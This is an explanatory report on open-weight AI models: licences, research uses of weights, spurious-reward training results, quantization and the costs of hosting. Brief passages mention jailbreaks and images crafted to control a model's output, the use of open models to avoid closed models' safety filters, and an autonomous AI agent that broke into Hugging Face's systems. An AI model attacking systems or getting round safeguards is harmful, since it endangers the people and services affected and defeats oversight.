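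The European Union's AI Act excuses the makers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that limits the number of users does not qualify, which rules out Llama. The exemption also excludes models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. A company can therefore gain from calling a medium-sized model open source, but the Act gives it much less reason to release its best model under a permissive licence.

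### A licence written for models

Software licences do not fit models well, because a release may contain weights, code, documentation and data, and different laws can apply to each. On 13 August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the OSI to approve OpenMDW-1.1, a licence written for model releases. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) presents it as a single permissive licence for everything in a release. It grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law, and places no restrictions on the model's outputs. Redistributors must keep a copy of the licence and the relevant notices.

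Nvidia uses this licence for Nemotron 3 Ultra and eighteen other models. By the end of August, OpenMDW (2026) had counted 48 groups of models and releases from 12 publishers under the licence or its earlier version.

The main argument on the OSI's public mailing list was about lawsuits. Apache 2.0 withdraws patent rights from anyone who sues over patents in the licensed work. OpenMDW-1.1 goes further and withdraws all rights from anyone who sues over patents or copyright, unless the other side sued first. A newspaper that used Nemotron in its office and then sued Nvidia for training the model on its articles would lose the right to use the model, even if it had a good case. Dolan answered that the OSI had previously approved a licence with a comparable provision.

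Chestek (2026), a lawyer, raised a different objection in *For Approval*, to the clause that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. Users cannot do this for training data they have never seen. Chestek worried that a court might treat the clause as a duty, in which case a model maker facing a lawsuit could declare a user in breach and terminate the licence. The user might then lose a whole business. The Linux Foundation replied in *For Approval* that the clause only allocates risk, and that the foundation's published guidance could make this clear. It also conceded that a revised text would not help users of models already released, because those models keep the licence they came with.

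The reviewers also disagreed about which standard to apply. In an exchange with Dolan, Richard Fontana, an open-source lawyer, argued against creating a special and presumably looser standard for AI licences. McCoy Smith, an OSI board member, replied that such licences must satisfy both the software definition and the AI definition. Others quoted by Dolan on 29 August were still arguing about the OSI's further requirement that a licence provide "software freedom", and one complained that the OSI had never defined the term. The OSI had not reached a decision by then, and RedMonk thought the objections might still cause the application to fail.

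Approval would make OpenMDW an open-source licence, but a model released under it could still fall short of open-source AI. The licence covers whatever the maker chooses to include, so a company could use it to release only the weights and disclose nothing about the training data.

### Leaked, delayed and very large models

In early March 2023, someone leaked LLaMA's weights by posting a link to them on the message board 4chan. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest version of the model on a laptop. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the files or helped people download them, but too many people already had copies for the requests to stop the spread.

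By the usual definition, the leak turned LLaMA into an open-weight model against Meta's wishes. Many hobbyists ran, studied and fine-tuned it, but they had no permission from Meta, and no cautious company could base a product on it. Llama 2, released that July, was a better model, but its licence mattered more to businesses because they needed permission as well as the weights.

Companies also announce open models before they release the weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights within eleven days. RedMonk finds that Chinese companies typically take 10 to 14 days, while American companies often take a hundred or more, if they release the weights at all. Meta released some Llama models on the day it announced them, but it took 96 days to release Llama 3.1 and never released a very large model called Behemoth. According to RedMonk, early delays were mostly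 for safety reviews, but recent ones are more likely to be for commercial reasons. Until the weights are released, the developer can be the only seller of a model it already advertises as open.

A model whose weights have been promised but not released is still closed, and the promise is only as credible as the company's record. Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, and Lambert noted on 17 October that the weights were not yet out. Mozilla puts such models in a separate category, "Weights promised, not shipped".

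A company may also open an older version and keep the current one closed. Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, according to PyTorch, and Meta had already launched version 1.3 in early September. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of version 1.3. The open model differs slightly from the original 1.2 because Meta gave it extra safety training, which Lambert estimates lowered its score by about one point on a widely used index of model quality.

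The right to run a very large model's weights is of limited use to people without the hardware. Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers, but Kimi K3 would need at least four of the same machines just to hold its weights. Most people who use K3 therefore have to pay Moonshot or a host, much as they would pay for a closed model. For them, the licence's clause about large hosts matters more than the right to download the weights, because the clause affects which companies can sell them access and at what price. They still have an advantage over users of a closed model, because they can switch hosts without changing models, and if Moonshot retired K3, other companies with copies could continue to run it.

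### Whether copyright covers weights

Most of these licences rest largely on copyright, which gives the owner the exclusive right to copy a work. The licence gives others permission to do so under certain conditions. RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright applies to weights. American law requires a human author, but software calculates the billions of numbers in a model. A model maker could answer that the weights express its engineers' choices of data and training design. Companies' terms also differ on which other rights they could rely on, such as patents or, in Europe, the special right that protects databases.

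If copyright does not apply to model weights, people who use models under MIT or Apache 2.0 lose very little, since they would hardly need permission to copy them. Restrictive licences would be much weaker. Meta could still argue that anyone who accepted its terms had made a contract, but a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who got the file from a stranger, as thousands of people did with LLaMA, may not have agreed to any terms. A gated download therefore protects the developer better than a public link, at least until someone shares a copy.

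Meta relied on copyright in 2023 when it asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a tool for downloading the leaked weights. GitHub took the tool down, and no court ruled on whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights. RedMonk observes that companies whose models others have distilled also cannot count on winning a copyright case, so they generally complain of broken terms of service.

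## What researchers gain from published weights

Even restrictive licences generally permit research, so access to the weights matters most to scientists. Researchers need only a paid interface to measure how well a model solves equations or how often it agrees to dangerous requests, and they can study most of the very best models only this way. If they can download the weights, they can also look inside the model, change it, keep a copy, and use it on data they are not allowed to send to anyone else.

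### What researchers do with weights

Anyone running a model on their own machine can record its activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute for each token, and alter some to see how the answer changes. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a team in Singapore that found several layers critical to safe behaviour in Llama 2 and Mistral models. The team edited those layers to make the models better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. Attackers can use the same access. Another team used knowledge of a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time.

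Researchers who have a model's weights can also retrain it however they choose. When Miller and colleagues examined OpenAI's fine-tuning service, customers could upload at most 512 megabytes of data, choose a few settings, and see only error and accuracy figures during training. They could not try a new training method or see which weights had changed. In 2021, Stanford researchers used GPT-2's public weights to develop prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task without changing most of its weights. Their paper has more than 4,000 citations.

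Researchers can also repeat an experiment on a downloaded model years later. They cannot do this with a closed model once its maker has changed or retired it, and sometimes they do not know which version they are testing. One team that assessed GPT-4's mathematics had to use the ChatGPT website, and OpenAI disclosed neither the exact version nor the setting that controls how random the answers are.

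Privacy rules may stop a hospital from sending patient records to an outside company, but its researchers can run an open-weight model on the hospital's own machines. Miller and colleagues give the example of SkinGPT-4, which combines an open language model with an image model. Its developers trained it on doctors' notes and pictures of skin diseases.

To see how researchers use weights, Miller and colleagues reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that mentioned each of eight open model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, in the title or abstract. They found 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed the weights, including 16 duplicates. Many did several of the things in this table.

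| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a paid interface |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | In a limited form |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Other changes to the model | 16% | No |
| Further general training on large datasets | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing models on different hardware | 1% | No |

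Miller and colleagues also found 137 papers that used closed models. In 129 of these, the researchers sent prompts to the models. In the other eight, which Miller and colleagues had to search for specifically, the researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's service. The comparison shows how much more varied research becomes when researchers have the weights, but not how common such research is, because the 258 papers were selected for needing weights.

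### How many papers use open-weight models

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Software then separated papers that used a model for research from those that only mentioned one or used it as a writing aid. This left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. The step that identified research use agreed with its reference labels 89% of the time.

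About 40% of the papers used a single family of models, probably in most cases as a tool for answering some other question. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these single-family papers used an open-weight family. The remaining papers used several families, often to compare them, and 87% of those from 2026 included at least one open-weight family. In total, about 72% of the 2026 papers used an open-weight family. Not all of these researchers needed the weights, since some may have paid a host to run the model or used one of the closed models that Alibaba sells under the Qwen name.

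Other counts give different figures because they cover different things. *Position* (2025) looked only at the titles and abstracts of preprints up to June 2024, and found 2,982 that named only closed models, 2,283 that named only open ones and 933 that named both. *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that 92% of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open-weight. Only 23% of the models in that count were language models, and the rest included models for images and proteins. Closed models started from a small base but grew by 336% a year between 2020 and 2023, compared with 20% for open ones.

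Scientists do not seem to choose open-weight models mainly because they are open. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that in 2026 a paper using a single model family had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model if it came from a Chinese institution, compared with 9.2% if it had no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5% respectively. If researchers in China valued openness more, they should also have used Llama and Gemma more. Price, language, performance and ease of access could all explain the pattern, and the data cannot separate them.

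Whether researchers use an open or a closed model affects what they can conclude. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains when a closed model is good enough and when a study needs a more open one, and criticizes researchers for often neither examining nor documenting their choice of model.

### Random rewards and the reliance on Qwen

Qwen is now the open-weight family researchers usually choose. Among the papers Dunivin studied from the first half of 2026, it appeared in 22% of those that used one model family and 62% of those that used more than one. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that by February 2026, 69% of the new derivative models they tracked on Hugging Face were based on Qwen. Researchers working on mathematical reasoning relied on it especially heavily, and a 2025 experiment showed how this could mislead them.

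Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, studied a common way of improving models at mathematics. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. The training software then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that problem. If one answer out of four is right, its advantage is about 1.7 and the others' are about −0.6. The software adjusts the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely.

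Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, but replaced the correct rewards with worse ones, including rewards decided by coin toss. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What the program rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
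| Certain wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding a model's answers at random during training produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Because the researchers had the weights, they could run the training themselves and look for the reason. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code, although it had no way of running the code. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, and those without it 28%. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening cut the score of one Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

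Random rewards don't depend on whether an answer is right, so something else had to push the model towards code. Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, a safeguard that stops training from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction. If the limit is 20% and a token has a probability of 85%, clipping stops pushing it down at 68%, but the upper limit would be 102%, so nothing stops it from rising. Habits that are already common can therefore become more common whatever the rewards are. When the researchers switched clipping off, the gains no longer appeared reliably. They could not have switched it off in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as Miller and colleagues describe it.

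*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. It attributes the gains to the model's existing accuracy, since random rewards go to fewer wrong answers when the model makes fewer mistakes.

Random rewards did little for model families other than Qwen. Ai2's OLMo 2 improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse. Shao and colleagues also retested two published training methods, one that used the model's own majority votes as rewards and one that trained on a single example problem. Both worked well on Qwen but often did not improve other models.

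A paper that tested a new reward only on Qwen could report a large improvement even if random rewards would have done nearly as well. Repeating the experiment on the same model would confirm the result without exposing the problem. The problem weakens the conclusions of many papers because so many groups started from the same few models. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on several model families and comparing them with random rewards.

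The same problem arises when only some of the rewards are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. Someone who studied only Qwen might conclude that errors in the checking program hardly matter.

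Some of the gains in *Spurious Rewards* may also come from how the researchers measured the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu included the paper among studies whose reported scores they compared with official or standardised results. If the starting score is too low, training can seem to teach mathematics when it only teaches the model to answer in the expected way. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to its instructions, and that even irrelevant filler text could raise its score. This measurement problem does not explain why the other model families failed to improve.

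### What the training data add

Researchers could not tell from the weights what in Qwen's training had made it respond this way. The model may have already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) checked this by giving models the first part of each MATH-500 problem and letting them continue. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

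Results on newer problems support the same conclusion. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after Alibaba had collected the training data, none of the flawed rewards added more than 4.5 points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so this is weak evidence by itself.

Alibaba acknowledges possible contamination in its technical report, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes. But it has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot search the data for the test problems. They can still study the model's internals. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) does this to investigate how this training might switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recalling stored answers. Such work may show that a model is recalling an answer, but not which document the answer came from.

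None of the eight families that Miller and colleagues studied came with its training data. Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo models, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used these checkpoints to repeat the random-reward experiment at different stages of OLMo 2's development. They tested the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, so it could not have memorised the answers.

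Mao and colleagues compared two OLMo checkpoints. Ai2 saved the first at the end of general training, after 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text. It saved the second after another 5 billion tokens, about 0.1% more training, on a selected mixture of higher-quality and task-focused data. They trained each checkpoint 16 times on the same pre-written answers with the same random rewards. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Because the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must have come from the models themselves, which means the extra training on different data had changed how OLMo responded to random rewards.

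The results varied widely between runs. In one run on answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint's score rose from 13.5% to 80%, although the average gain in that group of runs was only 4.5 points. This variation may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw little effect on OLMo 2, though they also used the finished model and a different test. Mao and colleagues show that memorised test problems cannot fully explain the effect and that random rewards can sometimes help models other than Qwen. They could link the effect to a particular change in the training data only because Ai2 had published both the checkpoints and the data.

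OLMo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025 with up to 32 billion weights, comes with the same kinds of material. Ai2 also offers a tool that searches the training data for passages matching a model's answer word for word. Apertus, the Swiss public model, has up to 70 billion weights, and its training data excludes websites that had opted out of AI training. With either model, a researcher can check whether the training data contained a test question, a book or someone's personal details. Finding a passage does not prove that the model learned an ability from it. Proving that would require retraining the model without the passage, which is usually too expensive for a university.

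### The limits of university computing

By the usual rule of thumb, OLMo 2's general training, with 7 billion weights and 3.9 trillion tokens, took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. A laboratory with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, each managing about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, would need about 19 months to do this. Training Nemotron 3 Ultra on the same chips would take about 65 years. Many academics have much less computing power. When Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics in 2024, only about one in ten had access to H100s.

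Published weights let universities avoid most of this cost. Most of the models in Miller and colleagues' study have between 7 and 70 billion weights and can run on one chip or a small cluster. In the experiment with identical answers, Mao and colleagues trained a small set of added weights for 500 steps and left the original weights unchanged.

Scientists use much smaller models than companies build. Trišović and colleagues found that by 2024 the median new model was 26 times as large as the median model that scientists adopted, up from 1.8 times about five years earlier. Almost three-quarters of new models had at least a billion weights, compared with just over a quarter of adopted ones. Cost is a plausible reason, though a biologist sorting pictures of cells may not need a larger model. Papers that used a model ten times as large received about 1.3 times as many citations. That may be because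 larger models produce better science, or because well-funded groups can afford larger models and get cited more anyway.

Most university groups cannot run very large models such as Kimi K3 themselves. Dunivin counted 16,125 papers in the first half of 2026 that used a single model family, and only 19 of them used a Kimi model, although published research lags behind new releases. Researchers who pay a company to host the model usually get only text back, so they cannot read its activations or change how it works.

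## What downstream developers can build and what it costs them

A company that puts a language model into a product usually needs only the model's answers, so it can rent an open-weight model from a host as easily as it can pay for a closed one. Having the weights matters when the company wants to change the model, keep its customers' data on its own machines, or run the model offline. The company then has to do work that a closed model's maker would otherwise do. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes an analyst who summarizes this work as "evaluate, fine-tune, quantize, deploy" and says most companies do it through Hugging Face, which Nvidia bought in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion.

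### Choosing and adapting a model

A model's size affects every later cost, so developers look for the smallest one that does the job. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of a company that builds apps with AI, told Gillin that businesses using the best models for easy tasks "are chartering a jet to cross the street". DevRev, which sells customer-support software, gets almost the same accuracy from open-weight models as from leading closed ones on a benchmark of business tasks. Because DevRev created the benchmark itself, other developers would learn more by collecting a few hundred of their own customers' requests, writing good answers to them, and running several models on the set. Licences narrow the choice further. In a survey for Mozilla, 31% of buyers gave priority to licensing terms and 26% to ownership.

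If no model is good enough as released, the developer can fine-tune one. Fine-tuning every weight takes far more memory than running the model. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for the latest adjustment, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past adjustments. A model with 30 billion weights therefore needs about 480 GB, which is more than a single chip can hold.

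Most developers avoid this with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, about 67 million, the developer adds two thin tables, one of 8,192 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,192. The program multiplies the thin tables together to get a table of the original size, then adds the result to the original. The thin tables have only 262,144 weights, 0.4% as many as the original. A company can keep one copy of the base model in memory and switch between sets of added weights for different customers or tasks.

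Developers can also rent the machines for fine-tuning. Hugging Face (2026) gives the example of Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the American start-up Thinking Machines, which offered only open-weight models at launch. Thinking Machines could sell the service without first training a large model of its own.

### Fitting the weights into memory

Makers usually train models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight.

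| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

At 4 bits, Muse Glimmer fits on a good consumer graphics card, and Muse Spark Open would fit on one of the 512 GB Apple computers that Meta used, with little room to spare. Two of those computers can hold Spark Open at 8 bits. Owen (2026), in *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers*, advises people with laptops to run Glimmer and to use Spark Open through a hosting provider or a team's shared machines.

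Reducing each weight from 16 bits to 4 is called quantization, and it works by rounding. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The program takes a small group of weights, say 32, and chooses a scale that fits the largest one into that range. If the largest weight is 0.7, the scale is 0.1. A weight of 0.34 is then stored as 3, and when the model runs, the program multiplies 3 by 0.1 to get 0.3. The error is 0.04, and a model with billions of weights can tolerate many small errors.

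Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which would bring Muse Spark Open to 459 GB. Overheads like this probably explain why the Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes rather than 1.4.

Rounding a model's weights to eight bits each usually barely reduces quality, and rounding to four bits reduces it a little, but the loss grows quickly below four. Some developers accept that larger loss. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists a 27-billion-weight model compressed to about one bit per weight, which takes up 3.9 GB and produces about 44 tokens a second on a laptop. Since rounding can damage some abilities more than others, developers need to repeat their tests on the compressed copy.

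Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its weights for each token. This cuts the arithmetic from about 1.6 trillion operations per token to 84 billion, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the router picks different experts for different tokens and its choices can't be predicted. Reading the experts from disk as the router picks them could take three seconds per token, since 42 billion weights take up 21 GB at 4 bits and a fast solid-state drive reads about 7 GB a second. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would help, but not enough for a product.

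Even when the weights are in memory, the time needed to read them limits how fast the model can generate text. Each token requires reading 21 GB, and Meta puts the Apple machine's memory speed at 1.2 terabytes a second, which allows at most 57 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower. Apple reports just over 36 tokens a second on four of these machines, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026).

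The stored keys and values of earlier tokens also need memory. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, each token adds about a third of a megabyte. One conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 GB, nearly as much as the model's weights at 4 bits. A developer who buys just enough memory for the weights will run out when customers upload long documents.

### Companies that repackage models

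Few developers compress models themselves, since someone has usually published a compressed copy within days of a release. The start-up Unsloth specialises in this. Its page for Muse Spark Open, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, gives a single command that downloads a 4-bit version and starts it as a server. The server accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer can switch an existing application to it without rewriting much code. Meta's licence still applies to the copy.

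Makers do some of this work, but outsiders do most of it. In December 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published an 8-bit version of Qwen4-35B-A3B, one of its new models. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Hugging Face had 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp reads, and Alibaba's team had made only 54 of them.

Chip companies repackage models to show off their hardware. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new models in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other companies. Many of AMD's were conversions of other companies' very large models, and AMD released no original model of that size, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. These conversions help buyers of AMD chips because a model tuned for Nvidia's chips may run slowly, or not at all, on a competitor's.

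### Renting from a host and owning machines

A host charges by the token, while a machine costs the same whether it is busy or idle. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $50 for the closed Claude Fable 5. The GLM-5.2 price gives a rough idea of what it costs to rent a model about as large as Muse Spark Open, since GLM-5, an earlier model in the same family, has 744 billion weights.

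Four Apple machines that together produce 36 tokens a second, day and night, would generate about 1.1 billion tokens in a year. Buying that many from a host at GLM-5.2's price would cost about $5,000. Apple charged about $9,500 for its 2025 machine with 512 GB of memory, so four would cost about $38,000 before electricity. Hosts also charge for the text that customers send in, which makes owning somewhat more competitive than these figures suggest, but hardly anyone keeps a private machine busy all night, so most owners would get fewer tokens for their money.

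A company with more customers would use a server with eight data-centre chips. As an illustration, suppose the server costs $24 an hour in total, including the purchase price, electricity and upkeep. Over a 730-hour month, its cost compares with the host's as follows.

| Output tokens per month | Host, at $4.40 per million | Own server, at $24 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $22 | $17,520 |
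| 500 million | $2,200 | $17,520 |
| 4 billion | $17,600 | $17,520 |
| 10 billion | $44,000 | $17,520, if one server can keep up |

The two cost the same at about 4 billion tokens a month, or 1,500 a second around the clock. If all the customers arrive during office hours, the server has to produce about 6,300 tokens a second during those hours and sits idle for the other three-quarters of the month. The company may need a second server for the busy hours, which doubles the cost.

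Hosts can charge so little because they process requests from many customers at once. A chip processing a hundred requests can read a block of weights from memory once and use it for every request that needs it. With routed experts, two requests may need mostly different blocks, so the saving is small until there are many requests. A host that combines the traffic of thousands of companies easily has enough, and having customers in different time zones keeps demand steadier through the day. A single company needs to be quite large to generate that much steady traffic on its own.

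A developer can run a small model of 15 GB on a computer the office already owns, so the extra cost is mostly electricity and setup time. But smaller models are lower in quality. On the quality index Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

Some companies run their own models for reasons other than price, such as avoiding a supplier's safety filters. In 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in a sustained attack. The security team tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the work, The AI Wire reports. The team finished the analysis with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. Attackers can also run open models without a supplier's filters.

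### What developers download and adapt

Qwen is the most common starting point for derivative models, according to figures from Hugging Face's report on the first seven months of 2026, quoted by Constellation Research.

| Base | Derivatives on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 151,448 |
| Google's models | 82,506 |
| Meta's models, including Llama | about 58,000 |
| Llama alone | about 32,000 |

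The two figures for Meta follow from the report's statement that Qwen has 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Llama. Unsloth ranks third, ahead of Meta, although many of the models it repackages are Qwen models. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, with or without a new release, and the total had passed 170,000 by the end of November.

Alibaba's own figure is more than 300,000, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Part of the difference may come from definitions. In March, Hugging Face counted about 113,000 models in the Qwen family, but more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen".

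The number of derivatives is also a poor measure of how much work people did. A hospital's year-long project and a file that a script converted overnight each count as one. If the count of Qwen derivatives includes all the GGUF conversions, they make up about 19% of it. Conversions help people who couldn't run the original model, but they are not new products.

Most downloads are of small models, even though companies keep announcing larger ones. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those with more than 100 billion account for only 1%. Between 2023 and 2025, the mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion weights because a minority of users moved to much bigger models. The rest hardly changed, and the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

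Most of these small models sort documents, tag text and run search engines rather than write prose. The best example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has about 22 million weights and turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers, so that a program can find sentences with similar meanings by comparing lists. Outside developers made it by fine-tuning a cut-down version of a Microsoft model. People and programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months.

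No group of human users downloads a file at that rate, but many companies have software that fetches the model again each time they test or restart an application. Hugging Face says that such automated systems inflate the figures for small models. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) also note that the counts include repeat downloads by the same user. There are also far more small models to download. Among the ten most popular models in each size class, the median model with 1 to 9 billion weights gets only about four times as many downloads as the median model with over 100 billion.

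Very large models also matter more than their 1% share of downloads, because a host can download Kimi K3 once and then serve it to thousands of customers. Although downloads are a reasonable measure of what people run on their own machines, they are a poor measure of how much people use each model.

### From trial to production

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But 51% of those using open models had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models.

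The 12-point gap is smaller among all the developers in the survey, because more of them use open models than closed ones. About 40% of the whole sample had an open model in production, and about 45% had a closed one. The gap also varies with company size. Among the 954 professional developers whose answers SlashData split this way, the rate for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at companies with more than 1,000 employees, while the rate for open models stayed between 53% and 57%. Small businesses thus put open models into production about as often as closed ones, and almost all of the gap comes from larger companies.

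SlashData concludes that the tools for running open models are immature. It argues that large companies can afford chips and engineers, so their rate of open-model use would also rise if money or expertise were the obstacle. The difficulties developers reported only partly fit this conclusion.

| Challenge with open models | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
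| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

Cost comes first in this list, but Mozilla argues that money isn't the problem. It points out that developers who had stopped using open models named cost no more often than those who still used them, and that they complained more about operating the models. This comparison is a better test than the ranking, though people don't always give their real reasons for quitting in a survey.

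Regional differences also suggest that experience and tools matter. In East Asia outside Greater China, where 89% of developers use open models, only 11% complained about deployment and 7% about fitting the model into existing systems. In South America, the figures were 30% and 26%. Each group had only about 150 people.

The gap at large companies has another plausible explanation. Makers of closed models sell them with security audits, terms for handling medical records and promises not to retain data, and Mozilla lists these among the areas where closed models still lead. A bank's legal department may quickly approve a model sold with these assurances but take months to approve one that the bank's own engineers installed. Better software would not remove that delay, although a host or consultancy could sell similar guarantees for open models.

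Maintenance continues for as long as the product is in use. According to Hugging Face, interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average before developers move on to newer ones. A company can ignore the newer models, but if it upgrades, it has to fine-tune the new model, because weights added to one model do not work on another, and then compress it and repeat all the tests. The company also has to fix security holes in the inference software. A hosting provider can take over most of this work, but the data then leave the company's machines, and some customers chose an open model to keep their data there.

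### Products and languages

Cursor, an American program for writing code with AI, offers models from several companies as well as its own, Composer. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes Composer as fine-tuned from a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model. Cursor could therefore leave the first and most expensive stage of training to another company and concentrate on improving the model's code editing. It now sells Composer alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both its suppliers and its competitors.

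Other projects, like the Welsh derivative of Nemotron 3 Super, serve people whose needs commercial models don't meet. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and releases them under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone. It works in fields with no signal, where they couldn't use a hosted model, whether open or closed.

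## Why companies give models away

Downstream developers such as Cursor avoid most of the cost of training. The company that trains the model pays that cost, and if it gives the model away, it usually hopes to gain something in return. The best-known explanation for doing so comes from an essay about ordinary software, written fifteen years before the transformer.

### Cheap complements

Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. In *Strategy Letter V*, the programmer Joel Spolsky (2002) concluded that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". These companies try to get many firms to make interchangeable versions of the complement, so that competition pushes its price down towards cost.

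Spolsky wanted to explain why profit-making companies paid large teams of programmers to write free software. IBM, for example, was turning into a consulting business. Companies hire consultants to help with their software, so IBM gained if the software was cheap. Microsoft had done something similar to the PC. It licensed an operating system to IBM but kept the right to license it to others, and hundreds of manufacturers soon copied IBM's machine. PCs became cheap, people bought more of them, and Microsoft sold more operating systems.

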